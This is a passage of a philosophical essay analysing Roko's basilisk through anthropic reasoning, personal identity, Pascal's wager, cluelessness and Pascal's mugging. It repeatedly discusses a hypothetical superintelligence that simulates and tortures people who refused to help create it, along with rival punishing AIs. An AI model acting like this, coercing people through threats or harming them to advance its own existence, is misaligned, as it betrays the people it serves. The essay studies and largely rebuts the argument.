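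*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) states the rule behind each answer. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you keep the ordinary probability of each possible world, then treat yourself as a random pick from a suitable group of observers in that world, called the reference class. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you treat yourself as a random pick from all possible observers, which raises the probability of worlds with more people in your situation.

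To apply the second rule to the million copies, we multiply the probability of each world by the number of people in it who are in your state of mind:

| World | Probability | People in your state | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI runs a million copies | 0.000001 | 1,000,001 | 1.000001 |
| There are no copies | 0.999999 | 1 | 0.999999 |

The weights add up to 2, and the million copies account for 1 of that, so your chance of being a copy is one half.

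Suppose complying would leave you 1,000 units worse off but would certainly spare you the punishment if you are a copy. If the chance that you are a copy is one in a million, complying is worthwhile only when the punishment is worse than a billion units. If the chance is one half, the punishment only has to be worse than 2,000 units. Someone who refuses to let tiny probabilities of enormous harms determine her choices can therefore reject the first calculation, but that principle doesn't apply to the second because a probability of one half isn't tiny.

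The self-sampling assumption can also give the higher figure if the reference class is wide enough. A forum post, *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, supposes that one person in 10,000 in the ordinary world asks whether to obey the basilisk, while almost everybody does in a world full of the AI's simulations. If you are a random pick from everyone, finding yourself asking the question multiplies the odds of the simulated world against the ordinary one by 10,000. But if you are a random pick only from the people asking it, you learn nothing. The assumption doesn't specify which reference class to use.

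The post calls the factor of 10,000 very clear evidence for the simulated world, but it doesn't say how likely that world was to begin with. If that starting probability was one in a million, the evidence raises it to only about 1 percent.

Philosophers have not agreed on a rule. A standard objection to the self-indication assumption is Bostrom's case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are undecided between two theories, one of which predicts a universe a trillion times larger than the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother with an experiment, because the theory with a trillion times more observers is already a trillion times more likely. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories started out about equally likely. It adds that a theory on which every planet has an unimaginable number of copies can start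 out so improbable that the number of observers doesn't make it likely.

In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković finds the main arguments for the self-indication assumption either flawed or inconclusive. Schwarz thinks halfers are probably right about the Sleeping Beauty problem if rationality requires our beliefs to fit with those we held earlier, and that thirders are if it doesn't. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) proposes that we take account of everything we know, including our particular memories. In our example, somebody has exactly your memories whether or not the AI copies you, so this proposal seems to leave your chance of being an exact copy at about one in a million.

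Even if the self-indication assumption is correct, the figure of one half depends on there being only two possible worlds. The rule gives more weight to every world with many people in your state of mind, whether or not anyone punishes them. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that somebody runs a billion harmless simulations of you. That world has a weight of about 1,000, so your chance of being a copy that faces punishment falls to about 1 in 1,000. For a reliable figure, you would need to know how likely every such world is and how many copies of you it contains. Armstrong notes that the rule gives no answer if the expected number of observers is infinite.

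### Choosing without a probability

Armstrong thinks we can often work out what to do without settling which rule is right, if we know how much the copies care about one another. The copies are identical, so they will all make the same choice, and we can ask which choice they would have wanted beforehand.

In our example, the expected number of people in your state of mind is two, and the expected number of copies facing punishment is one. Suppose everyone who complies loses 1,000 units of welfare, and every copy who refuses suffers harm *H*. If you care about the total welfare of everyone in your state, complying lowers it by an expected 2,000 units and prevents an expected harm of *H*, so it is worthwhile if *H* is above 2,000. If you instead care about their average welfare in each world, complying lowers it by 1,000 units and prevents an expected harm of about a millionth of *H*, so *H*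 has to be above a billion. These are the same two thresholds as before.

The decision theory also matters. According to Armstrong, an evidential decision theorist who uses the self-sampling assumption generally makes the same choices as a causal decision theorist who uses the self-indication assumption. The evidential theorist gives extra weight to a choice because her copies will make it too, while the causal theorist gives more weight to worlds with many copies. So rejecting the self-indication assumption isn't enough to avoid the higher figure. We also need to know how to treat choices that our copies share.

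### What Dr. Evil knows that we don't

Dr. Evil learned about his duplicate from people who never lie, but nobody has received a message like that from a future AI. We chose one in a million as the probability that the copies exist only to have a number to work with, and we can't get the real probability from any argument about indifference.

To show what would count as evidence, Elga retells a story by the philosopher Hartry Field about a maintenance man who is dusting some brains in vats. He notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of those brains feel just as he does, he has a very good reason to wonder whether he is one of them, but someone who has only heard the story does not. Elga thinks it is reasonable to give very little credence to the idea that our senses deceive us about what the world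 contains, even if we can't rule it out. Readers of the basilisk argument are like people who have only heard the story. This could change if people learned to copy minds and began running large numbers of simulations.

An AI would also need a great deal of information to make the copies. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections or more, and much of what distinguishes one person's state of mind from another's depends on them. Once somebody has died and their brain has decayed, their messages, photographs and medical records may not contain enough information to reconstruct it. Intelligence alone doesn't solve this, because many different minds could have left the same records. Even if only 100 yes-or-no facts about a person's mind were missing, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, candidates. The AI might be able to scan people who were still alive when it arrived, but it would have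 to work out what their brains had been like years earlier, when they made their choice.

The AI could settle for rough copies, or for the roughly average human minds that Horosphere suggested. A rough copy doesn't feel exactly as you do, so Elga's principle no longer applies to the two of you. Adlam gives an example in which researchers make two copies of a woman and dye one's hair blue and the other's green. If one dye stings the eyes, the copies are no longer in the same state of mind, and which hair colour the woman with sore eyes has is an ordinary question about the world. Rough copies are not enough for the Dr. Evil argument, but that doesn't prove you are the original. If you knew that most people with experiences broadly like yours were simulations, you would still have reason to worry.

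The AI must also want to run the copies. A simulated person who agrees to help can't bring the AI into existence any sooner. As before, a bluff would influence the original person just as well, and here it would also save the computing power needed to simulate a million minds.

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* suggests that the AI might also be motivated by fear that it is itself a simulation, and that someone will punish it unless it runs simulations of its own. A commenter replies that an AI with this fear would try to please whoever was simulating it, which probably wouldn't involve spending time on people who died long ago. Another commenter mentions Rolf Nelson's idea that humans could commit themselves to simulating hostile AIs and punishing the cruel ones. An AI that took this seriously would have a reason to treat us well. Doubt about whether it is in a simulation gives an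 AI no reason to be cruel unless it has some reason to think that its simulator favours cruelty.

### Would a later copy's suffering be yours?

If you are already a copy, the suffering will be yours in the same sense as any of your future experiences, because the AI will torture the person who is now deciding. Theories of personal identity matter more if you are confident that you are the original and the AI will copy you after your death.

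One view is that you continue to exist only if your body or brain does, so a copy made after your death would be somebody else, even if it resembled you exactly. Another view is that you continue to exist if someone has enough of your memories, intentions and character, connected to yours in the right way. A copy could then be you. But if there were a million copies, they would be different people from one another once their experiences differed, so they couldn't all be you.

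Parfit responded in *Reasons and Persons* that we should care about psychological continuity rather than identity, and that one person can be continuous with several later people. On this view, you may have as much reason to fear an exact copy's future pain as your own. You would have less reason if the AI had guessed most of the copy's memories.

*Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017) considers the possibility that people with identical minds are a single person with several bodies. Suppose Dr. Evil has one body on the moon and two on Earth, all in the same state of mind. When he opens the door, he will split into one person who sees the moon and another who sees the Earth. The paper argues that he should have the same credences as someone who accepts the indifference principle, so he should be two-thirds confident that he will see the Earth. If this is right, Dr. Evil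 can't escape the threat by insisting that Dup is someone else.

Armstrong points out that even a completely selfish person has to care about some future version of herself, or she would never plan anything. Her choices depend on which versions she counts as herself, and he thinks we should work that out from her preferences, not the other way round. A selfish person who doesn't care about copies made after her death therefore has no reason to help the AI for their sake.

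If your copies are conscious, torturing a million of them would still be as terrible as torturing a million strangers. But helping to build the AI could create more victims than it spares, as with the misaligned punisher. Preventing anyone from building it would protect your copies and everyone else.

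## Rival punishers and unknown preferences

Even if some future AI would punish you for refusing to help it, refusing could still be safer, because a different AI might punish you for helping. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have made the same kind of objection to Pascal's wager, an argument for believing in God that has much in common with Roko's.

### Pascal's wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal set out the wager in notes for his unfinished *Pensées* (1670). He argued that everyone has to bet for or against God's existence, which he did not try to prove, and that believing is the better bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* presents his main argument with the matrix below, where ∞ is the value of salvation and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are any finite values.

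| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Don't believe | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

Let *p* be your probability that God exists. Believing has an expected utility of ∞ × *p* + *f*₁ × (1 − *p*), which is infinite for any *p* above zero. Not believing has an expected utility of *f*₂ × *p* + *f*₃ × (1 − *p*), which is finite. So you should believe unless you are certain that God doesn't exist.

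Pascal had first tried a simpler argument with no probabilities in it. If God exists, the believer gains everything, and if not, she loses nothing. He then imagined an opponent replying that he might "wager too much", since a religious life has costs. Roko's argument can't take this shortcut either, because complying costs *c* even if no AI ever punishes anyone. It needs something like Pascal's main argument:

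| | The punisher comes to exist | It never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | −*c* | −*c* |
| Refuse | −*H* | 0 |

If *p* is now the probability that the punisher comes to exist, complying is better when *p* × *H* is greater than *c*. This is the earlier condition with *p* in place of *d*, and it again applies only if the AI punishes every refuser and no helper. The matrix also assumes that no other AI punishes anybody.

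A defender could suppose that the punishment is infinitely bad, so that any *p* above zero would be enough. But if complying leaves even a tiny chance of punishment, both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility can't rank them. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek found a similar problem in Pascal's argument. Someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger still has some chance of ending up a believer, so that choice also has infinite expected utility. Other philosophers have proposed ranking infinite prospects by how likely they are. With the basilisk, we would then again have to ask which act makes punishment less likely.

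### Many gods and many AIs

Pascal's matrix has a column for only one God. Denis Diderot objected in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way", and the philosopher John Mackie later added Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. James Cargile showed that the list is easy to extend, since for every real number we can imagine a god who likes contemplating that number more than anything else. If each god rewards only its own followers, then by Pascal's reasoning we should believe in all of them, which nobody can do. William James suggested that God might deny the reward to people who believe only to get it.

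We can imagine rivals to Roko's punisher just as easily. One AI might punish people who hastened AI recklessly, because its makers gave it something like our attitude to people who endanger others. Another might punish people who give in to threats, to make threats less profitable. A third might reward people who refuse to give in, for the same reason.

The next table adds these rivals one at a time, with invented probabilities. As before, *H* is 10¹⁵ and *c* is 1,000, so complying is worthwhile only if *d* is above one in a trillion. The last AI punishes nobody, but the table counts missing its reward of 10¹⁵ units as a punishment of that size, because both have the same effect on the comparison.

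| Possible AI | Probability (in trillionths) | *d* so far (in trillionths) | Expected gain from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes people who refuse to help | 5 | 5 | 4,000 |
| Punishes people who hastened AI recklessly | 3 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Punishes people who give in to threats | 2 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Rewards people who refuse | 1 | −1 | −2,000 |

By this arithmetic, someone who has thought of only the first AI should comply. After adding the third, she should refuse because complying requires some sacrifice and brings no benefit. After adding the fourth, she should refuse even if complying required no sacrifice. But if the first probability were 8 in a trillion instead of 5, she should comply.

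It isn't clear what complying would involve. Roko's AI wanted people to spend their money on reducing existential risk, while Horosphere concluded that a person entangled with the basilisk should speed up AI progress. Speeding it up carelessly may increase existential risk. If several AIs are possible, helping one may also make another less likely. If only one AI were possible and it was certain to arrive, it would have much less to gain from threatening people.

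### Are the rivals as likely as the punisher?

Defenders of Pascal usually reply that some gods are more probable than others. George Schlesinger proposes that when several bets have infinite expected value, we should choose the one most likely to pay off. Jeff Jordan dismisses outlandish gods because no tradition supports them. William Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis, since perfection implies all the traits people traditionally ascribe to God, whereas hypotheses about other gods need extra details. James Franklin argues that Pascal was writing for Parisians in 1660 who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka answers that these Parisians also knew about Judaism, Islam and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined more religions.

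Horosphere defends the basilisk in much the same way. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to want to exist, whereas an AI that tortures people for obeying basilisks has to both expect basilisks and object to them. Roko's version is also far better known than its rivals, so its threat could influence more people. Horosphere calls it "Schelling-ish", after the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who can't communicate tend to settle on whichever option stands out. AIs that don't care about humans might even act as a bloc, since they would all accept human suffering in exchange for a better chance of existing. And unlike Cargile's gods, a superintelligence is something many people expect others to build.

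The size of the stakes makes this reply stronger. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of an AI that punishes refusers. For the rivals to bring *d* to within one in a trillion of zero, their combined probability would have to match that chance to within one part in a million, which would be a remarkable coincidence. A defender can therefore accept any number of rivals and still say that *d* must differ from zero.

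This is a good reason to doubt that *d* is almost exactly zero, but it doesn't tell us whether *d* is positive or negative. If the rivals are slightly more likely than the punisher, the same enormous stakes make complying a terrible mistake. The defender has to know which is more likely, but nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, so there is no record of what one would punish.

Horosphere's reasons are inconclusive. The simplest AI to imagine would ignore what we did, which adds nothing to *d*. Human laws often punish people for endangering others but seldom for failing to give their money away, so an AI with roughly human values seems more likely to punish reckless helpers than people who weren't involved. The basilisk's fame may not support Horosphere's argument either, because most people who know about the basilisk reject it. A commenter who argued with Horosphere doubted that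 what stands out to poorly informed humans has much influence on which AI comes to exist. The same commenter thought that AIs without human values would probably differ from one another as much as they differ from us, which makes a bloc less likely.

A rival AI that punishes people for giving in to threats gains no more by doing so after the fact than Roko's AI does, unless it values the punishment for its own sake. So the earlier doubts about whether an AI would carry out its threat lower the probability of both punishments, and we have no good way to say which they lower more.

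### When do unknown possibilities cancel out?

If you had good grounds for thinking that helping and refusing were equally likely to bring punishment, *d* would be zero and you should refuse, to save the resources that helping would take. If you knew that refusing was riskier by more than one in a trillion, you should help, at least if you think such tiny probabilities should guide your choices. But you might have no adequate grounds for either belief. Philosophers call this cluelessness, and it is easy to mistake for believing that the probabilities are equal.

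The philosopher Derek Leben seems to make this mistake in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), a paper on whether to create AI at all. He starts with the possibility that a superintelligence destroys humanity, which he treats as an infinite loss. He then adds the possibility that humanity dies out because it lacks a superintelligence that could have saved it. As long as both are plausible, he says, the infinite losses cancel out. That leaves finite benefits such as an end to poverty and disease, so he concludes that we should create AI. But if extinction is a very large finite loss, the two possibilities cancel only if they are equally likely. If extinction is a loss of 10¹⁵ units and has a probability of 2 percent with AI and 1 percent without it, creating AI adds an expected loss of 10¹³ units, which may far exceed the benefits. If the losses are infinite, the calculation again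 can't rank the two options.

A natural argument for equal probabilities uses the principle of indifference, which requires you to give possibilities equal credence when you have no more evidence for one than for another. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), explains why this principle can't be right without restrictions. Suppose you know only that she is about to take a book from her shelf and that its cover is a single colour. The principle gives a probability of one half that the book is red if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth if you divide them into ten colours.

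The same thing happens with AIs. If we divide them into those that punish refusers and those that punish helpers, each group gets half the probability and *d* is zero. If we give equal probability to the four AIs in the table, three of them count against helping and *d* is negative. And if we split Roko's punisher into one AI that wants paperclips, another that wants staples, and so on, we can make *d* positive.

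Greaves still thinks indifference works in some cases. Helping an old lady across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But for every story like this, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her has that result. Greaves concludes that we should give the two stories in each pair equal credence, so they make no difference to the expected value of helping. The more arbitrary punishers cancel out in the same way. For example, an AI that tortures everyone who donated on a Tuesday is no more plausible than one that tortures everyone who didn't.

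Greaves's "complex" cases are harder. In these, we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable consequences will tend to be substantially better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Those arguments are too different to be symmetrical, so we have no reason to give them exactly equal weight.

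*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that this distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. If her distinction holds, the more serious rivals to the basilisk are in the same category as the bednets. An AI's wish to have existed sooner and a society's dislike of recklessness are different kinds of reason, and nobody has a scale for comparing them. The many-gods objection therefore shows that the defender hasn't established a positive *d*, but it can't show that *d* is zero.

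### Choosing when *d* has no clear sign

Someone who is clueless can represent her beliefs with a range of probabilities, as Weatherson suggested for Dr. Evil. Suppose that, as far as she can tell, any value of *d* from −3 to +5 in a trillion is equally defensible. With the same stakes as before, complying is then worth anything from −4,000 to +4,000 units. Greaves considers three rules for such cases:

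- On the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some other act is better on every estimate. Complying and refusing are both permissible.
- On the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no other act is better on any estimate. Neither is permissible.
- On the supervaluational rule, an act is definitely permissible if every estimate agrees that nothing beats it, and definitely impermissible if something beats it on every estimate. Here the estimates disagree, so it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible.

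Greaves tentatively prefers the supervaluational rule, because it best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. She also allows that a sceptic may be right that a rational person settles on one precise probability and acts on it. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) finds a permissive rule like the liberal one plausible. He argues that it is in tension with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money.

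Being clueless is different from knowing that *d* is exactly zero. If *d* were zero, losing one dollar by complying would be enough reason to refuse. With the range above, refusing is better on every estimate only if complying means giving up more than 5,000 units. If the punishment were 100,000 times worse, that threshold would rise to 500 million. So a bigger threat doesn't give a clueless person a reason to comply, but it does make the ordinary drawbacks of complying too small to settle the matter.

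The range may be too narrow, because it covers only AIs that somebody has thought of. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we have never thought of many possible consequences of our acts and know others only vaguely. We can't assume that the missing possibilities resemble the ones we know, because we tend to come up with ideas that interest us or circulate among our friends. This applies to Roko's basilisk, which people have heard of because it makes a memorable story, and that is a poor guide to how likely it is.

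To illustrate the problem, DiGiovanni estimates the value of research on keeping AI under human control, using admittedly wild guesses. One calculation gives an expected value of +0.0058. Lowering the value of a future run by benevolent humans from 2 to 0.2, with everything else unchanged, gives −0.0122. On this view, we can call one act better than another only if it does better on every reasonable set of guesses, and for impartial altruists almost no act passes that test.

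*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* replies that we should be less confident that all the premises are true than that the conclusion is false. For example, we can reasonably expect that starting a nuclear war would make the world worse. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, answers that we can't directly perceive which act has better total consequences, so an intuition about the total is only as good as our grasp of the consequences. The fallibilist reply is convincing for nuclear war, whose effects we understand fairly well, but less so for the basilisk. Many people's certainty that obeying it would be absurd is not evidence about what superintelligences punish.

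### Does "carry on as before" follow?

Cluelessness alone doesn't show that you *should* ignore the basilisk. The liberal rule permits you to ignore it, but also permits you to comply. Suspending judgement doesn't get you out of choosing, since not helping is already one of the two options.

One candidate is "bracketing", a proposal by Kollin and colleagues (2025) that we set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide on the rest. Suppose you could kick a puppy in front of someone who works in AI safety. His outrage might make him work harder and help prevent human extinction, or it might have the opposite effect. You don't know which, but you know that kicking the puppy hurts it, so you shouldn't. Likewise, you don't know how complying would affect your treatment by future AIs, but you know it would cost you $1,000.

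It is hard to decide what to set aside. If we could ignore every AI except Roko's punisher, then under bracketing we should comply. Dividing the consequences by the person they affect doesn't help someone who fears for herself, because the $1,000 and the torture would both affect her. She could instead divide them by time and count only the years whose consequences she can assess, but she would need a reason to leave out the rest.

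In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that the best-motivated ways of dividing up consequences still leave us clueless, and applies the idea to moral outlooks instead. Suppose you give 90 percent of your weight to an outlook on which two acts can't be compared, and the rest to outlooks on which they can, such as following your conscience. On this view, you should set the first aside and decide by the others. For most people, this favours refusing, because they have families to support and promises to keep, and they may think it wrong to help build something that tortures people. Someone who believes that a benevolent AI would save many lives might reach the opposite conclusion, but she would then be helping to save those lives, and the threat would add nothing to her reasons.

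Greaves points out that people also must choose careers and decide whether to have children without being able to weigh all the reasons, and that most learn to live with this. She suspects that someone who was paralysed by every such choice would have something close to a mental illness. So it can be reasonable to refuse to act on the threat without first proving that refusing is safer.

Ignoring the basilisk means carrying on with what you were already doing. A nurse who ignores it goes on nursing, while an engineer who ignores it may go on speeding up AI, which is what some versions of the punisher want. The rival punishers give neither of them a clear reason to change what they are doing. The engineer may have other reasons to stop speeding up AI, such as the danger it poses to everyone, and she can assess those without guessing what a future AI would want from her.

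## Tiny probabilities of enormous harm: Pascal's mugging

Suppose someone answered these doubts about rival punishers and showed that complying reduces the probability of punishment by a very small amount, *d*. If complying means giving up 1,000 units of utility and the punishment would take away 10¹⁵, complying has the higher expected utility whenever *d* is above one in a trillion. If a critic then showed that *d* is only one in 10²⁰, a defender could imagine a punishment a billion times worse, and complying would again have the higher expected utility.

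Few people would pay because of this reasoning, but it is hard to explain what is wrong with it. It is an example of Pascal's mugging, in which a promise or threat is so large that, however improbable it is, maximising expected utility means giving in. Unlike Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging does not require infinite values.

### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 cubed, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the mugger's number, is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, continued in a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes.

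The threat is extremely improbable, but Yudkowsky points out that its probability is still far greater than one divided by the number of victims. He considers an AI that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the idea that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Roughly, each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves the hypothesis's starting probability. If adding an arrow to the threat takes 10 more bits, going from two arrows to three divides the probability by 1,024 but raises the number of victims from 7.6 trillion to a number too long to write down.

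Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than conclude that we should pay. He worries that an AI built to follow the calculation would hand over the money, whereas a person can dismiss the threat. As with the rival punishers, opposing possibilities would protect such an AI only if they cancelled out exactly.

One commenter asked why paying should make the deaths less likely rather than more. Another answered that the mugger said it would, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The mugger's statement is weak evidence, but we have no statement at all from Roko's punisher.

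Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal refuses, because the larger the promised sum, the less he believes the promise. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal says there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has such powers and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, which gives the offer an expected value of 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶, or 100 happy days. If 10 livres are worth one happy day, that is 100 times what Pascal would give up, so he hands over his wallet.

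Pascal was more careful at the start of the conversation, when he gave larger promises lower probabilities. If he gives a promise of 100 livres a 1 in 1,000 chance and a promise of 20,000 livres a 1 in 200,000 chance, each is worth a tenth of a livre, and the mugger gains nothing by promising more. He later made the mistake of naming one probability for every possible promise and letting the mugger choose the size. Someone who settles on a value for *d* before asking how bad the punishment might be makes the same mistake. A worse punishment may take more resources, and fewer possible AIs would choose to inflict it, so *d* should fall as *H* rises. We need to know whether it falls fast enough to offset the rise in *H*.

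### When expected utility has no value

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proves that expected utility can be undefined for one kind of ideal reasoner. This agent considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express and that fits the evidence so far. For each one, a program could calculate a positive lower bound on the probability the agent gives it. The expected utility of an act is a sum with one term for each hypothesis. If the agent's utility function is computable and has no upper or lower limit, infinitely many of these terms have a size of at least 1, so the sum never settles on a value.

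This happens because some fairly short programs produce extremely large numbers. If we list all programs in order and record the largest output so far, the record keeps overtaking any function that a computer could calculate. The agent's probabilities have a computable minimum, so they can't shrink fast enough to compensate. If utility is bounded, meaning that it stays between some minimum and maximum, the sum always converges. Under de Blanc's assumptions, an agent with a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities only if that function is bounded.

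An agent with unbounded utility would therefore not be obliged to pay the mugger or comply with the punisher, because it couldn't determine whether paying is better than refusing. It would have the same problem with ordinary choices, such as whether to get out of bed. The theorem doesn't show that human utilities are bounded, since nobody considers every computable hypothesis. To avoid the problem, we would have to make probabilities shrink faster as the stakes grow, limit the stakes, or stop choosing by expected utility.

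### Making the probabilities shrink faster

The economist Robin Hanson suggested the first of these in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. It is rare for one person to control the fate of a vast number of others, and the more people there are in the story, the rarer that position is. Suppose the lives of *N* people depend on one person's decision. If you consider yourself a random pick from all *N* + 1 of them, your chance of being the one who decides is 1/(*N* + 1). Let *q* be the probability that the rest of the mugger's story is true. The expected number of lives you save by paying is then

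*q* × *N* ÷ (*N* + 1),

which is less than *q* however large *N* is. If *q* is one in a trillion, your five dollars save less than a trillionth of a life. This is known as a leverage penalty. It also escapes de Blanc's theorem, because the probabilities no longer have a computable minimum.

Yudkowsky objected that a person who applied the penalty consistently could not believe some claims even with overwhelming evidence. Suppose a physicist seems to have discovered a process that would let her help 10⁵⁰ people. The penalty gives the discovery a starting probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁰. In principle, 17 independent tests that each favoured the discovery by 1,000 to 1 would make it likely, but the chance that she is hallucinating the tests is far greater than 1 in 10⁵⁰, so nothing she saw could convince her.

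The penalty also protects less against Roko's AI than against the mugger, because the AI threatens you with your own suffering, so your choice involves no power over anyone else. We could try to extend the penalty to moments of a life. If the threat is 10¹⁵ days of torture, you could treat today as a random pick from those days and the day you decide. The chance that today is the day you decide would then be about 1 in 10¹⁵, which cancels the size of the threat. But this relies on something like the self-sampling assumption, which is one of several disputed rules.

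Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more ordinary correction in 2011. He argued that we shouldn't take a rough estimate of expected value literally, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high. We already know something about how much good acts of that kind usually do, and we should combine this with the estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. If both follow bell curves and the typical act does no good on balance, the adjusted value is

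*E* × *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *t*²),

where *E* is the estimate, *t* is its likely error, and *s* is how much such acts usually vary.

The five earlier guesses about the basilisk's premises gave complying an expected benefit of 50 billion units. Suppose the likely error is also 50 billion, which is generously small for a product of five guesses, and that most decisions about $1,000 make a person better or worse off by about 1,000 units. The adjusted benefit is then 0.00002 units, far less than the cost of 1,000. If the threat were ten times worse and the error also ten times larger, the adjusted benefit would be ten times smaller. A mugger who raises the stakes without offering better evidence therefore gives us less reason to comply.

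These figures depend heavily on the bell curves, which make extreme values almost impossible. A prior belief that gave extreme values more probability, as we would need for the sizes of cities or fortunes, would reduce a large estimate much less. Karnofsky's correction also doesn't help when the odds are known, as in a fair lottery with a trillion tickets, because there is no rough estimate to correct. But nobody knows the odds of the basilisk, and every figure for *d* in this debate is a guess, so the correction fits the argument for complying better than it fits some of the philosophers' examples.

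### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

If utility is bounded, so that no outcome can be worse than −*M*, complying is worthwhile only if *d* is above *c*/*M*, whatever the AI threatens. If *M* is a billion and *c* is 1,000, *d* has to be above one in a million. But an *M* of 10¹⁵ would give no protection in our original example, because the punishment there was exactly that bad. So the limit has to be fairly low, and a low limit has strange effects even when the numbers are far from astronomical.

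Suppose that *n* years of torture have a utility of −*M* × *n* ÷ (*n* + 1,000,000). A billion years of torture are then 99.9 percent as bad as torture can get, and a trillion years are 99.9999 percent as bad. Someone with this utility function would accept a thousand times more torture to make it very slightly less likely, preferring a 10 percent chance of a trillion years to a 10.02 percent chance of a billion years.

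In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) find lower limits on value especially hard to believe. Extra years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they add up, even if extra years of happy life eventually add less and less value. They also object to limits on the total value of the world. If the world were already near the upper limit because of wonderful events in remote galaxies long ago, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value.

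That second objection matters less to someone who fears only for herself. She could also say that her *attitude to risk* has a limit, even if the badness of suffering does not. Standard expected utility theory allows this, because utility need not be proportional to value and so can be bounded. But for bad outcomes, a bounded utility function amounts to a taste for extreme gambles, and the example about torture still describes her choices.

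In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, attitudes to risk adjust the probabilities instead of the utilities, but this doesn't remove the problem. A chance *p* of an outcome with utility *u* contributes *r*(*p*) × *u*, where *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. As long as *r*(*p*) is above zero, a large enough threat can still outweigh its low probability.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

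In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have defended versions of this idea, which Monton named Nicolausian discounting. It matches how people live. For example, they don't stay indoors to avoid the tiny chance of being hit by a meteorite.

The simplest version of the rule fails because we can describe the same outcome in more or less detail. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an offer of a 50% chance of ten years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and if we ignored every one of them, the offer would be worthless. The same problem arises with the basilisk, because the probability that *some* AI punishes you may be above the threshold even if the probability for each particular design is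 below it.

To avoid this, Beckstead and Thomas describe a repaired version called tail discounting. Under this rule, you ignore a bad outcome only if the probability of getting that outcome *or anything worse* is below the threshold, and a good outcome only if the probability of getting it or anything better is below the threshold. Ignored outcomes can then only break ties. If your total chance of suffering something at least as bad as the punishment is below the threshold, you should refuse, because refusing leaves you 1,000 units better off once the punishment is ignored.

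Tail discounting depends on the chance of punishment, though, not on *d*. Suppose the threshold is one in a billion, and your chance of punishment is one in a million if you refuse and two in a trillion less if you comply. Both chances are above the threshold, so expected utility still applies, and complying gains 2,000 units and gives up 1,000. A person could instead ignore small *differences* in probability, but then if a million people could each reduce the risk of a disaster by one in a million, each might have reason to do nothing, although together they could prevent it.

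Small risks also add up. Suppose you can press a button that gives you a dollar and has a one in two million chance of killing you. If you ignore probabilities below one in a million, you should press it every time. After ten million presses, you would have about a 99 percent chance of being dead. Yoaav Isaacs argued against Smith in 2016 that ignoring low probabilities leads, given some very plausible reasoning about dominance, to accepting arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. A defender of the threshold can apply it to a whole plan instead of to each press, but then needs a principled way to decide where one plan ends and the next begins.

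Petra Kosonen has shown that people who discount probabilities below some threshold are open to money pumps, sequences of trades in which they predictably lose. This is because a probability can cross the threshold as events unfold. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that you will have to take a gamble, and the gamble has a 1 in 5,000 chance of ruining you. Your chance of ruin today is 1 in 5 million, so with a threshold of 1 in a million you would sell your insurance against it for a penny. If you then had to take the gamble, you would pay a great deal to buy the insurance back.

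### Asking less of a rational choice

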